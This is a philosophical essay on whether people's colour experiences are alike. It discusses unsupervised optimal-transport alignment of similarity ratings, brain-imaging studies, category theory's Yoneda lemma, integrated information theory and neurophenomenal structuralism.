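Researchers usually compare two people's colour similarity ratings by correlating them. They pair Ana's rating of how similar red and yellow are with Ben's, do the same for every other pair of colours, and calculate how closely the two lists agree. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) object that this method assumes a red chip gives both people corresponding experiences, which is what the comparison was meant to find out.

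In her uneven table, Ana rates red–yellow 5, yellow–green 3, red–blue and green–blue 4, and the other two pairs 1. If Ben's red and green are swapped relative to hers, he rates red–yellow 3 and yellow–green 5, and gives the other pairs the same ratings as she does. The correlation between the two lists is 0.71, which looks like fairly good agreement, and we couldn't tell from it that his colours are swapped.

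In unsupervised alignment, we take the names off Ben's chips and look for the matching that best preserves the differences. Let D_ij be the difference between colours *i* and *j* for Ana (10 minus her rating), and D′_kl the difference between chips *k* and *l* for Ben. Kawakita and colleagues use a technique called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which looks for the "transport plan" Γ that makes this sum as small as possible:

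*Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² × Γ_ik × Γ_jl*

The sum runs over every choice of *i* and *j* from Ana's colours and *k* and *l* from Ben's. Γ_ik is the weight the plan gives to matching Ana's colour *i* to Ben's chip *k*. The weights for each colour add up to the same total, ¼ when there are four colours. The sum is large if the plan matches two colours that are close together for Ana to two chips that are far apart for Ben.

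For Ana and the swapped Ben, the best plan is this one:

| | Ben's red chip | Ben's yellow chip | Ben's green chip | Ben's blue chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's red | 0 | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| Ana's yellow | 0 | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| Ana's green | ¼ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana's blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |

Its sum is 0, because every difference for Ana equals the corresponding difference for Ben. If we instead match each colour to the chip with the same name, red–yellow is 5 for Ana and 7 for Ben, and yellow–green is 7 for Ana and 5 for Ben. Each mismatch adds 2² × ¼ × ¼ = ¼ to the sum and counts twice, once for each order of the two colours, so the total is 1. A plan that spreads every colour evenly over all four chips gives about 21.9. Only one plan gives 0, because the uneven table has no non-trivial symmetry. With Ana's first table, eight plans would give 0, and the method could not choose among them.

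The name "optimal transport" comes from the problem of moving piles of sand to new places with the least work. In the ordinary problem, we know how far each pile is from each destination. But nobody knows how far Ana's red is from Ben's red, so the Gromov–Wasserstein version uses only the distances between colours within each person's map.

Four colours allow 24 one-to-one matchings, but 93 allow about 10¹⁴⁴, too many to check. Kawakita and colleagues use a program that starts from a random plan and improves it step by step. They add a term to the sum that favours spread-out plans, which helps the program avoid getting stuck on a poor one. They run it 200 times and keep the plan with the smallest sum, calculated without the extra term. They don't look at the colour names until the end, when they count how many colours the plan has matched to themselves.

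### Ratings of 93 colours

Kawakita and colleagues recruited native English speakers online. After excluding inattentive or inconsistent participants, they had 426 from the general population, whom they call colour-neurotypical. Another 548 people described themselves as colour-blind. The researchers gave them a version of the Ishihara test, in which people read numbers made of coloured dots, and kept 257, whom they call colour-atypical. Most of these probably have some form of red–green colour blindness. Each participant saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked on an eight-step scale.

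The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore formed groups of 128 people and pooled 75 ratings from each person, which gave 9,600 ratings per group, or a little over two per pair. They fitted a map of 93 points to each group's ratings, much as in multidimensional scaling, and aligned the groups by the distances on their maps. They compared two neurotypical groups, two atypical groups, and one group of each kind, and repeated each comparison with 20 random choices of participants. The table gives the average percentage of colours for which the same colour in the other group was the best match, or among the best three or five.

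| Groups compared | Best match | Best three | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colour-neurotypical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Two colour-atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One of each | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The program reached a rate of 51% using only distances, even though many of the 93 colours are near neighbours. The 20 repetitions are not fully independent, because each one uses 256 of the 257 colour-atypical participants and divides them differently into two groups of 128.

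The neurotypical result is relevant to hidden swaps. If the pooled ratings were nearly symmetrical between red and green, a plan that exchanged them would fit about as well as the right one, and the program would probably have chosen it in several of the 20 repetitions. The average of 94% for the best five makes that unlikely. At the level of groups, colour space therefore seems asymmetrical enough to distinguish which colour is which, which agrees with what Hardin and MacLaury argued from particular asymmetries.

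### Why the correlation was misleading

The choice of method matters when comparing a neurotypical group with an atypical one. In the example that Kawakita and colleagues describe in detail, the two groups' distances had a correlation of 0.66, but the best plan matched only one colour in 93 to itself, as expected from chance. The two maps are similar overall, but on the atypical map the reddish colours are close to the greenish ones. This difference barely affects the correlation, which averages over all pairs of colours, but it does affect the matching of a particular red, which depends on what is near it. In simulations, the researchers made pairs of maps with correlations of about 0.7, and the alignment ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

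The plans with the smallest sums were wrong, so some wrong matchings preserved the distances better than the right one did. The program therefore didn't simply fail to find the right matching.

Colour-blind people may well see some blues and yellows as everyone else does, judging by the woman with one colour-blind eye whom Graham and Hsia tested. The transport plan can't show this, because it has to match all 93 colours at once, and where one map crowds two regions together, the mismatch can disrupt the matching elsewhere. The two groups also did slightly different versions of the task. One rated from 0 to 7 and the other from −4 to 4 with no zero, and the discs appeared in different positions. These differences probably matter little, since red–green colour blindness would itself bring reds and greens together.

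### What pooling and words can hide

The researchers pooled ratings, so they compared groups rather than individuals. Suppose one person in twenty has red and green swapped. Each group of 128 would then include about six such people, and their ratings would barely change the group's map. The study therefore gives Ana good reason to think that most people's colour structures are alike, but not that Ben's is like hers.

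Kawakita and colleagues estimate that aligning individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person. At the pace of the original experiment, that would take each person about eight hours. They plan to attempt this alignment, and in an October talk Tsuchiya (2025) listed work on individuals by Togashi and colleagues among the group's ongoing projects.

Their second caution is that the ratings may reflect concepts as well as how colours look. Everyone in the study spoke English, and Ben might rate pink as close to red because he has learned that pink is a pale red. If his colours are swapped but he relies partly on such knowledge, his ratings will be closer to Ana's than his experiences are, and the swap will be harder to detect. It may be impossible to remove the influence of words. Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that language and the structure of experience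 shape each other. On their account, language may have emerged as people aligned their internal representations, and more structured language then became easier to develop.

### Individuals

Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, built a separate three-dimensional map for each participant by using only 58 colours, which participants compared three at a time. A person's own map predicted judgements that had not been used to build it better than other people's maps did, and better than a standard colour space meant to match human perception. So people differ reliably in which colours they judge alike.

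The maps fell into two clusters. In one, the colours formed more distinct categories, and in the other they shaded into one another more continuously. Colours may look more sharply divided to some people than to others, but the same clusters could appear if some people thought of a colour's name before judging and others did not. Either way, Ana's and Ben's ratings are unlikely to be exactly isomorphic, and the practical question is how large the mismatch is. Zimnicki and Rogers did not set out to compare this mismatch with the changes that a red–green swap would make.

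### Children

If similarity ratings mostly reflected what people learn about colour words, young children should rate colours differently from adults. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a touch-screen task, designed by Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues, in which children rated pairs of colours on a four-point scale. The team tested children aged 3 to 12 in Japan, children aged 6 to 8 in China, and Japanese adults. The maps of colour similarity were quite alike across ages and between the two countries, which suggests that the main structure is in place early. The evidence is fairly coarse, because the task used only nine colours and about half of the three-year-olds didn't complete it reliably. Those who did may have been the ones who knew the most colour words.

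Moriguchi and colleagues also found that the ratings of some pairs changed with age, and took this as a sign of subtle changes in colour experience. Bosten and Franklin (2025) showed in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age* that noise can explain the changes. They simulated each child by taking the ratings of a random adult from the study and making some of them random, from 20% for three-year-olds down to 5% for twelve-year-olds. The simulated children showed the same trends as the real ones.

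For example, suppose adults always rate a pair 1, the bottom of the scale. A child who agrees but presses a random button one time in five will average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3, since random presses average 2.5. Errors can only raise the rating, so younger children seem to see the pair differently even if they don't. The higher average is therefore not evidence of a difference in how they see it, though there may still be one, since noise also hides small differences.

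Bosten and Franklin object more generally that similarity tasks cannot isolate the qualities of experience. Models of colour signals near the start of the visual system already account well for the maps produced from people's ratings. If Ana and Ben agree mainly because they have similar eyes, we can learn little from their matching ratings about the later processes on which experience may depend. A defender of the method can rightly reply that experience depends on the early signals too, and that the participants were judging how the colours looked to them. But the ratings provide no evidence against the view that experience could vary while those signals stay the same. Kawakita and colleagues similarly concede that a measured map only approximates the structure of experience.

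### Colour responses in different brains

Brain scans provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's ratings. In *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, Bannert and Bartels (2025) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to study brain areas laid out like a map of the visual field. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*, they matched up the participants' brains using their responses to black-and-white stimuli, and could then work out which colour a person was looking at from other people's brain responses.

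Like Kawakita and colleagues, Bannert and Bartels didn't use colour to line up what they were comparing, so the agreement about colour wasn't built in. The pattern of colour responses differs from one visual area to another but is consistent between people. The University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* reports that Bannert and Bartels suspect some functional or evolutionary pressure behind this pattern. If they are right, the layout affects how well people see.

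This makes an undiscovered difference between Ana's brain and Ben's a little less likely, at least on a large scale. But the study was small, with 15 participants, all with normal colour vision, and three colours at two brightness levels, according to Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way?* The scans also measure activity over millimetres of tissue, so they may miss how individual neurons respond to colour. Similar responses don't guarantee similar experiences either. Bannert said, "We can't say that one person's red looks the same as another person's red."

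### A necessary condition

Some of the publicity about the 93-colour study was less careful. The philosopher Keith Allen quotes a *New Scientist* report that called it "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same subjective experiences of colour. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, Allen takes the researchers' hypothesis to be that two people's experiences are identical if they have the same overall structure and different if they don't. He objects that people could share a structure without sharing the colours. Besides inverted colours and zombies, he mentions large language models, which can produce colour similarities that match human ones, but this doesn't show that they see colours.

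Kawakita and colleagues agree with Allen on this point. They write that a match between two structures is necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences, and they give language models as an example of why. The researchers Moharramipour and Lau criticised an earlier version of the paper. Kawakita and colleagues replied in *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023* that they assume identical qualia must have identical similarity relations, but do not claim the converse. Allen's objection therefore counts against the *New Scientist* headline and not against the published paper.

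The alignment counts against a third possibility, that people's colour structures differ greatly. If we rule that out, the earlier hypotheses *S* (tomatoes look the same to Ana and Ben) and *D* (they look different although the structures are the same) both become more probable, but the odds between them don't change. This is still progress, because Ana now has more reason to think that Ben's colours are arranged like hers.

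The researchers' assumption is plausible for the likenesses themselves but less plausible for people's ratings of them. If Ana can overlook the likeness between turquoise and green until she takes up painting, two people with the same experiences can give different ratings. A failed alignment could therefore reflect a difference in attention or vocabulary rather than in experience. This worry is minor for colour-blind people, since they also fail to tell apart colours that others easily distinguish. But it matters for the small differences between people with normal colour vision.

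Allen also argues that if Ana sees red differently from Ben, she must see every other colour differently too, even if their colour experiences have the same structure. This is right for some cases. If Ben's colours are a shrunken copy of Ana's, almost all of them differ. But if he only has red and green swapped, pure yellow can look the same to both. To rule this out, Allen would need to add that how yellow looks depends on which quality has red's place in the structure.

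Tsuchiya is more ambitious in his own work than in the joint paper. In a 2025 talk he introduced a theorem from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the mappings between them, and summarised it as "If the relations are the same, the two are the same." If this is true of experiences and the list of relations is complete, matching structures would be enough for having the same experiences after all.

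## The claim that an experience is nothing over and above its relations

Tsuchiya's summary of the theorem comes close to the individuation thesis, the view that an experience is the one it is only because of its relations to other experiences. The thesis is attractive because, if it were true, words could convey everything about an experience.

If true, this claim would also make experience easier to study. Loorits (2014) points out in *Structural qualia* that three plausible claims can't all be true: that the natural sciences analyse everything they study in terms of structure, that consciousness has something over and above its structure, and that the natural sciences can explain consciousness. Chalmers denies that traditional natural science can fully explain consciousness, whereas Loorits denies that consciousness has anything over and above its structure.

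People who agree with Loorits about this disagree about which relations make up the structure. These may be relations between one experience and others, as the individuation thesis requires, or relations between the parts of a single experience.

### The Yoneda lemma

Tsuchiya's theorem is a consequence of the Yoneda lemma, a basic result of category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow ends where another begins, the two combine into a single arrow, and when three arrows combine it doesn't matter which two we combine first. Every object also has an identity arrow to itself, and combining it with another arrow leaves that arrow unchanged. Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021), in *A relational approach to consciousness*, give an example with three objects, the experiences of a red sunset, a red crayon and red wine. An arrow between two of them means that their colours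 are nearly indistinguishable.

Two objects in a category are isomorphic if there is an arrow from each to the other and combining the two arrows, in either order, gives an identity arrow. In the example, "isomorphic" means "nearly indistinguishable".

Let Hom(A, X) be the set of arrows from A to X, and let Hom(A, –) be the list of these sets for every object X. The lemma concerns any object A and any list F of the same kind (strictly, a functor from the category to sets):

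*The natural transformations from Hom(A, –) to F correspond one-to-one to the members of F(A).*

A natural transformation converts the entries of one list into entries of the other in a way that respects how arrows combine. If F is Hom(B, –), each conversion of A's arrows into B's arrows corresponds to one arrow from B to A. If the conversion has an inverse, there is also an arrow from A to B, and the two cancel out. Therefore:

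*Hom(A, –) and Hom(B, –) are naturally equivalent if and only if A and B are isomorphic.*

Two objects are isomorphic exactly when they have the same relations to every object in the category, including themselves. In the colour example, this follows because the crayon is nearly indistinguishable from itself. If the wine is nearly indistinguishable from everything the crayon is, then the wine is nearly indistinguishable from the crayon. Tsuchiya and Saigo admit that the result isn't surprising in such simple categories, and expect more from categories with several kinds of arrow between the same two objects.

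The lemma doesn't establish the individuation thesis, because it shows only that things are the same "up to isomorphism", meaning in the respects that the arrows capture. Tsuchiya and Saigo's example is the category of sets, in which {a, b, c, d, e} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} are isomorphic although no letter is a number. Two experiences could likewise be isomorphic but differ in a quality that no arrow captures. To get the individuation thesis, we have to assume that the arrows capture everything about an experience, which is what the thesis itself claims.

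The lemma also compares objects within one category, whereas Ana's colours form one category and Ben's another. To apply the lemma to her red and his, we would need arrows between her experiences and his, and nobody knows how to find out what those arrows are. Even if the two categories match perfectly, the lemma doesn't imply that the matching experiences are alike.

Tsuchiya and Saigo recommend the method for cases in which a direct comparison is difficult, such as between colours at the centre and the edge of the visual field. But the lemma also requires us to check the relation between A and B. In Ana's first table, red and green are both rated 4 with yellow and 4 with blue, yet she thinks they have almost nothing in common. If we left out the red–green rating, we would wrongly conclude that they look the same. The indirect method is safer if there are close neighbours. If some shade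 differs by 0.1 from both A and B, and differences behave like distances, then A and B differ by at most 0.2.

### Do similarity ratings form a category?

In Tsuchiya and Saigo's example, if the sunset is nearly indistinguishable from the crayon and the crayon from the wine, the sunset must be nearly indistinguishable from the wine. Goodman's grey cards are a counterexample to this rule. Le (2025), in *Enriched Categories Applied to Qualia Spaces*, gives a similar case in which people count two colours as similar if their similarity rating is above a cut-off. Green is similar to turquoise and turquoise to blue, but green isn't similar to blue, so these similarities don't form a category.

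Tsuchiya, Saigo and Phillips had already proposed a remedy in *Enriched category as a model of qualia structure* (2022). They replace each arrow between two colours with a number that measures how different the colours are. The rule for combining arrows then becomes a rule that the direct difference between two colours can't be greater than the sum of the differences along a path through a third. Each colour must also differ from itself by 0.

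Ana's table of differences for five colours passes this test. For example, red and green differ by 9, which is less than the total of 3 + 8 = 11 through orange. Her ratings of the red square, the red circle and the blue circle fail it. So whether people's ratings form a category of this kind is an empirical question. A project described by FQxI, an institute that funds research on foundational questions, set out to test this for colours and other experiences.

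Le also points out that arrows connect two objects at a time, but some relations hold among three or more, and it is an open question how to extend the approach to them. This matters for colour, because "orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow" relates three colours, and Palmer relied on such relations to rule out most of the possible swaps.

### Can relations do all the work?

A relation seems to require things that it relates. If red is only whatever is close to orange and far from green, and orange and green are only whatever stands in such relations to red, it is unclear what things the relations hold between. This is why Kleiner's definition of a structure begins with a set of points.

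A defender can reply that the items exist but have no nature apart from their relations. The number 3 may be like this, since there seems to be nothing more to it than its place among the numbers. *Categorical AI phenomenology* (2026) mentions a more radical option, which is to talk only about arrows and not objects, because every object in a category has exactly one identity arrow. But the identity arrows would then play the role that the objects did, and we would still face Newman's problem of saying what makes an arrow a felt likeness and not some other relation.

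The comparison with numbers also fails if a quality space has a symmetry. In Ana's first table, red and green have the same pattern of ratings. A defender can say that they are two colours because each is rated 1 with the other and not with itself. This explains why there are two, but not how a day when Ana sees only red differs from a day when she sees only green. A better defence would be to argue that actual colour space has no symmetries.

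Another objection is to holism, the view that each quality depends on all the others. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* discusses the worry that people with different quality spaces would then have no qualities in common. For example, yellow could not look the same to Ana as to a person with red–green colour blindness, because he has fewer colours to contrast it with. But the woman with one colour-blind eye whom Graham and Hsia tested matched the yellow she saw with that eye to a yellow she saw with the other, which seems to be a counterexample. A holist can answer that both yellows belonged to one person, who had the full range of colours.

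One reply, given in the paper on structuralist methodology, is to weaken the claim. Researchers can use relations to tell qualities apart without assuming that the relations make the qualities what they are. This is enough for their research, but it gives up the individuation thesis. Someone who wants to keep the thesis could say instead that two qualities are alike to the degree that their places in the space are alike, so a small difference elsewhere in the space makes only a tiny difference to yellow.

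Tsuchiya and Saigo accept holism about colour and support it with evidence from brain damage. Such damage can remove all colour from part of the visual field, but they know of no patient who lost the experience of red and kept the other colours. They infer that no colour experience can occur without the whole set of relations. However, the same cells often help to signal several colours, so damage would probably affect many colours at once even if each colour had an intrinsic quality.

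The thesis also has trouble with an isolated experience. Suppose a creature has only one experience in its life, an unchanging red. The red has no other experiences to relate to, so the thesis implies that it has no character, but it seems that it would look like something. Tsuchiya and Saigo allow relations to colours that the creature isn't currently seeing, which helps if it could have seen green. If it couldn't have had any other experience, the defender has to say that the red looks like nothing in particular. We may doubt that such a creature would see red as we do, so this isn't absurd, but it still counts against the thesis.

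Finally, two experiences might have the same relations and yet feel different. A critic whom Tsuchiya and Saigo quote imagines an unfamiliar organism called Karl, who finds one shape more like a second than a third. We can infer that his experiences are related in the same way, but not whether they are shades of red, shades of green or smells. Tsuchiya and Saigo reply that enough relations would settle this. More relations rule out more possibilities, and the relations among colours may not fit smells. But no number of relations can rule out a set of unfamiliar qualities that fits all of them. A defender of the thesis has to deny this possibility, as with the inverted spectrum, and the Yoneda lemma provides no reason to deny it.

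### Structure inside an experience

Many of these difficulties disappear if the structure is inside each experience. Loorits thinks that red seems simple only because we don't notice its parts. He adopts a hypothesis from the neuroscientists Francis Crick and Christof Koch. When Ana sees a tomato, a small group of neurons for red becomes very active and slightly excites the groups for blood, strawberries and everything else she associates with red. Some of these associations are innate. Each is too weak for her to notice, but together they affect what she does and says. According to Loorits, this network of associations is the look of red.

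Loorits takes his main example from Dennett. A low note on a guitar seems to have one simple quality. If Ana first listens to the note's overtones, the higher tones it contains, on their own, she can then hear them in the note and realises that they were there all along. Loorits thinks she will no longer find it conceivable that a sound with these overtones could sound like a trumpet. He predicts that a device that strengthened the associations of red would reveal red's parts in the same way, and he accepts that a quality whose parts could not be revealed like this would be evidence against his view.

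The overtones have qualities of their own, so Ana has only replaced one quality with several. Loorits answers that a part has no felt quality until we notice it, and that we could then analyse its quality in the same way. But this analysis is less promising for red than for the guitar note. The string vibrates at all those frequencies at once, whereas it is hard to believe that Ana would find strawberries in the look of red if she attended closely enough. If the device made her think of strawberries, she might conclude that the thought accompanies the colour and isn't part of it.

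Loorits's view is also holistic. Tomatoes contribute to Ana's experience of red only through what they mean to her, which depends on their associations with other things, including red. He accepts that each person has a unique network of associations that changes over time, so if Ana wore a red dress at her graduation, red may have looked slightly different to her ever since.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, avoids the problem of the isolated experience. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, hold that each experience feels as it does because of its own parts and the relations that bind them, "not relative to something else". They sum up the theory as the claim that all quality is structure.

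Grasso and colleagues' best-developed example is the feeling of extension in space. A word on a page fills a region of Ana's visual field, which they call a spot. The spot contains smaller spots, lies inside larger ones and overlaps its neighbours, and two overlapping spots make up a larger spot. They argue that a region without these relations wouldn't feel extended.

They then look for a physical system whose parts affect one another in a matching pattern. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory* why a grid of connected units has such a pattern. In a row of five units with connections between neighbours, a group of units counts only if we can't divide it in two without cutting a connection. Units 2, 3 and 4 count, but 2 and 4 without 3 don't, because no connection joins them. Of the 31 possible groups, 15 count, and these contain and overlap one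 another as stretches of a line do. If all the connections run in one direction, the groups also have an order, which the theory associates with the feeling of time passing.

This account predicts, for example, that damage to the visual cortex that leaves a blind area also distorts the space around it. Researchers are now testing this.

Colour is much harder for the theory to explain than space, because Ana can find parts in a region of space but not in red. Grasso and colleagues conjecture that each colour has an inner structure called a kernel, which comes from a small group of densely connected neurons. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, call this notion a placeholder. They suggest using people's similarity ratings to look for the feature that makes red's kernel more like orange's than blue's. Nobody can yet do this for a brain.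 Barrett and colleagues report that the theory's main quantity, Φ, is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. The claim that all quality is structure therefore has the least support for colours, the usual examples of intrinsic quality.

The theory gives every experience an intrinsic quality, so it is also not a version of the individuation thesis. Tononi and his colleagues deny only that such qualities are simple. They hold that red resembles orange because of the intrinsic quality of each, so this resemblance doesn't make red what it is.

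### What Ana could tell Ben

How much Ana can communicate depends on whether the structure lies between experiences or inside them. Suppose we measure the difference between two chords by counting the notes that appear in only one of them. C–E and E–G differ by 2, as do E–G and G–B, while C–E and G–B differ by 4. If we add the same low A to all three chords, the sound of each one changes, but the differences are still 2, 2 and 4. Someone who knows only these numbers can't tell whether the A is there.

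According to the individuation thesis, an experience is nothing over and above its relations to other experiences. Ana could then in principle tell Ben everything about her colour experiences by describing how they are related, provided that he understands the relations. But someone born blind who learned the same relations would also know everything about the look of red, which is hard to accept. A defender can borrow a reply from Loorits, who distinguishes knowing about a structure from having that structure in one's own brain. On this reply, the blind person would lack the experience but wouldn't be missing any fact about it.

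If the structure is inside each experience, Ana's similarity ratings are like the numbers for the chords. Ben could agree with all of them while his red had a different inner structure from hers. Hendren and colleagues agree with Kawakita and colleagues that such a match doesn't guarantee the same experience. Ana couldn't convey the inner structure of her red by describing it more carefully, because she can't detect its parts. But a neuroscientist who discovered that structure could describe it to both of them. The look of red would be ineffable in the sense that Ana can't put it into words, but not in the stronger sense that no system of symbols could convey it.

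Loorits (2019), in *Phenomenal Consciousness as a Structure in Our Brains*, answers the objection that if experiences were wholly private, nobody could talk about them. He says that people can describe a private structure by referring to something public with a similar structure. If Ana dreams a tune, she can tell Ben which song it was, and he will know its rhythm and pitches because the song has the same structure. This would also work for the look of red only if that look is itself a structure. Someone who believes in intrinsic qualities will say that Ana can describe only red's place among the colours.

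Such a person can also ask whether two experiences with the same inner structure could feel different. Grasso and colleagues expect grids of neurons to explain both visual space and the felt space of the body, but the two feel different. They could say that the difference comes from what fills each space, such as colour in one and pressure in the other. But proponents of the theory have yet to find the inner structure of some qualities, including colour and pressure.

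## Neurophenomenal structuralism

Integrated information theorists expect to find the inner structure of each experience in the brain, whereas Lyre looks there for the pattern of similarities between experiences. His programme, neurophenomenal structuralism, combines two claims. The first is the individuation thesis, that an experience's place in a phenomenal structure, such as the space of colours, fully determines which experience it is. The second, which we can call the mirroring thesis, is that the structure of certain brain states mirrors the phenomenal structure. If red looks more like orange than like green to Ana, her brain state for red should be closer to the one for orange than to the one for green.

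The programme is meant to explain what a conscious experience is like, not why a state is conscious at all. On Lyre's view, Ana sees red when she is in a state with a certain place among the possible colour experiences and some general mechanism makes that state conscious. So he need not accept that Palmer's colour machine sees colours just because its states are related in the right way.

### What mirroring requires

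Lyre allows several brain states to correspond to the same experience, since brains change and someone who loses a few neurons may go on seeing colours as before. An isomorphism would rule this out, so he asks for a surjective homomorphism from brain states to experiences, which is a map that preserves relations and reaches every experience.

Suppose, unrealistically, that all that matters in a brain area is how many times per second its cells fire. The table gives invented rates in two areas for four brain states, two of which accompany experiences of red.

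| Brain state | Ana's experience | Rate in area X | Rate in area Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | red | 10 | 10 |
| b | red | 12 | 12 |
| c | orange | 18 | 35 |
| d | green | 40 | 40 |

The relation to preserve is "at least as close to". If one state is at least as close to a second as to a third, the experience that goes with it must be at least as much like the second state's experience as the third's. Area X meets this condition. For example, state c is closer to b than to d, and orange is more like red than like green. State c is also closer to b than to a, which the condition allows because a and b both go with red.

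Area Y fails, because c is closer to d than to a or b, although orange isn't more like green than like red. But a scientist who knew the rates could tell from either area which colour Ana was seeing. So an area can carry full information about colours without mirroring how they look.

### A constraint on neural correlates

Many neuroscientists look for the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that goes with an experience. But some activity goes with an experience only because it causes the experience, results from it, or coincides with it in a small sample. To exclude such cases, Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) propose a structural similarity constraint in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*. Under this constraint, activity counts as a proper correlate of a range of experiences only if it preserves the similarities among those experiences.

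Researchers therefore have to look for a neural system whose states match the whole colour space, rather than for the correlate of a single shade of red, because one brain state on its own has no similarities to preserve. Fink and colleagues also recommend mapping each participant's experiences separately before combining data from several people, since people's colour spaces differ.

The constraint doesn't depend on the individuation thesis. Fink and colleagues make only the methodological claim that scientists identify experiences by their place in a structure. Someone who believes in intrinsic qualities can accept this claim. They say they are sympathetic to the individuation thesis but set it aside in that paper.

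Lyre defends the thesis in his own article. He asks how we could explain the similarities among colours if their qualities were intrinsic and therefore unrelated. This argument seems weak, because intrinsic features can be related. Ana's height doesn't depend on Ben's, but she is taller than he is because of the height each of them has. Lyre says he has no conclusive argument against intrinsic qualities.

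He also argues that experience reduces to brain activity. He reasons that if the neural structure copies every relation in the phenomenal structure, including the causal ones, it accounts for everything that experience causes. He assumes that experiences could not differ without a difference in the brain, whatever the laws of nature were. He admits that his only argument for this is that it fits the programme's physicalist spirit. A dualist could accept the mirroring thesis and say that laws of nature connect the two structures.

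### Eight colours in the visual cortex

Fink and colleagues illustrate the constraint with an earlier experiment. In *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, Brouwer and Heeger (2009) used functional magnetic resonance imaging to scan five people with normal colour vision as they viewed eight hues. The hues were equal in lightness and evenly spaced on a ring around grey in a standard, perceptually uniform colour space. Each appeared for a second and a half while the participants watched for a particular sequence of letters, so they weren't judging the colours.

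The researchers trained a program on the activity patterns from all but one scanning run, then had it identify the colours in the remaining run. They also reduced the patterns in each area to the two dimensions along which they varied most, and checked whether neighbouring hues on the ring were also neighbours in those two dimensions. The table gives the results for the combined data. Guessing would have identified 12.5% of the colours.

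| Brain area | Colours identified | Did similar hues produce similar patterns? |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 93% | not consistently |
| V2 and V3 | 73% each | partly |
| V4 | 73% | yes, in a nearly circular loop |
| VO1 | 48% | yes, with one exception |
| MT+ | 32% | no |

V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, is like area Y in the invented example. Its patterns were the easiest to tell apart, but the pattern for orange wasn't between those for red and yellow. In another test, Brouwer and Heeger left one colour out of the training data and tried to identify it from the patterns for the others. Accuracy in V1 fell from 81% to 45%, but in V4 and VO1 it hardly changed.

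Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is currently the best candidate for the proper correlate of colour experience, and that V1 probably processes colour at an earlier stage. This is their interpretation of work by Brouwer and Heeger, who were studying how the brain represents colour and not looking for the correlate of experience.

The evidence for V4 is suggestive but limited. Activity patterns in VO1 also roughly followed the order of the hues, so the constraint doesn't single out one area. Fink and colleagues accept that several areas might pass and treat the constraint as a way to compare candidates. In V1, some pairs of dimensions also arranged the patterns in a ring, but they accounted for less than 2% of the variation, compared with about 11% for the main pair. The scanner could also have missed an order at a finer scale. Brouwer and Heeger took the similarities from a standard colour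 space, not from their participants' own judgements, so they didn't do the individual mapping that Fink and colleagues recommend.

A ring of eight evenly spaced points is also a very simple structure with 16 symmetries, and many things unrelated to colour form a ring, such as the directions of the compass. Fink and colleagues concede that if researchers describe experience too simply, for example only by how many experiences a person can distinguish, they might find a match anywhere in the brain, which is much like Newman's problem. They expect the constraint to work better for colour as a whole, because the full colour space is complicated and asymmetrical.

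### Does the brain use the geometry?

Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, think that a matching geometry is not enough. They point out that researchers compare brain activity with a quality space built from people's reports, not with experience directly. If a neural structure mirrors experience but doesn't affect the reports, the reports can't be evidence about it. So the structure that mirrors experience must shape what people say and do in a way that preserves the similarities. Paßler and Doerig derive four criteria from this.

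Their sensitivity criterion requires that a change in the structure make a difference to later processing. The physical positions of cells fail this test, because moving a cell while keeping all its connections would not change how the rest of the brain responds. This is a difficulty for Lyre, who thinks neural maps are among the structures that mirror experience. In these maps, neighbouring cells respond to similar features. He could reply that the relevant structure is how the cells are connected, not where they are.

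The organization criterion requires that the difference be systematic, with similar states having similar effects. In the American Revolution, the rebels used one lantern if the British were coming by land and two if they were coming by sea. This code was arbitrary. It would have been systematic if the rebels had signaled the size of the army by the brightness of a lantern, so that a slightly brighter light meant a slightly larger army. Paßler and Doerig use this criterion against integrated information theory. On that theory, disabling an inactive cell can change the experience, although it doesn't change what the person reports. The theory's supporters will probably answer that experience can change without a change in the report.

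The exploitation criterion requires that later processes use the similarities between neural patterns. Suppose that V4's patterns for red and orange overlap a lot, but the next stage passes on only the strongest signal. The signal passed on for orange then differs as much from the one for red as from the one for blue. Paßler and Doerig note that other researchers have proposed such a mechanism for colour. If V4's only output worked this way, people's graded judgements of similarity would have to come from somewhere else, and V4 would be a poor candidate even though its patterns form a loop.

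Finally, Paßler and Doerig's contextualization criterion requires researchers to consider how an area is connected to the rest of the brain. One area might represent colours on two axes, red–green and blue–yellow, and another might represent emotions on two axes, pleasant–unpleasant and calm–excited. If the two spaces had the same geometry, researchers could not tell from the geometry alone which area represented colours and which represented emotions. Paßler and Doerig say that the two groups of cells could even exchange roles if someone rewired their connections.

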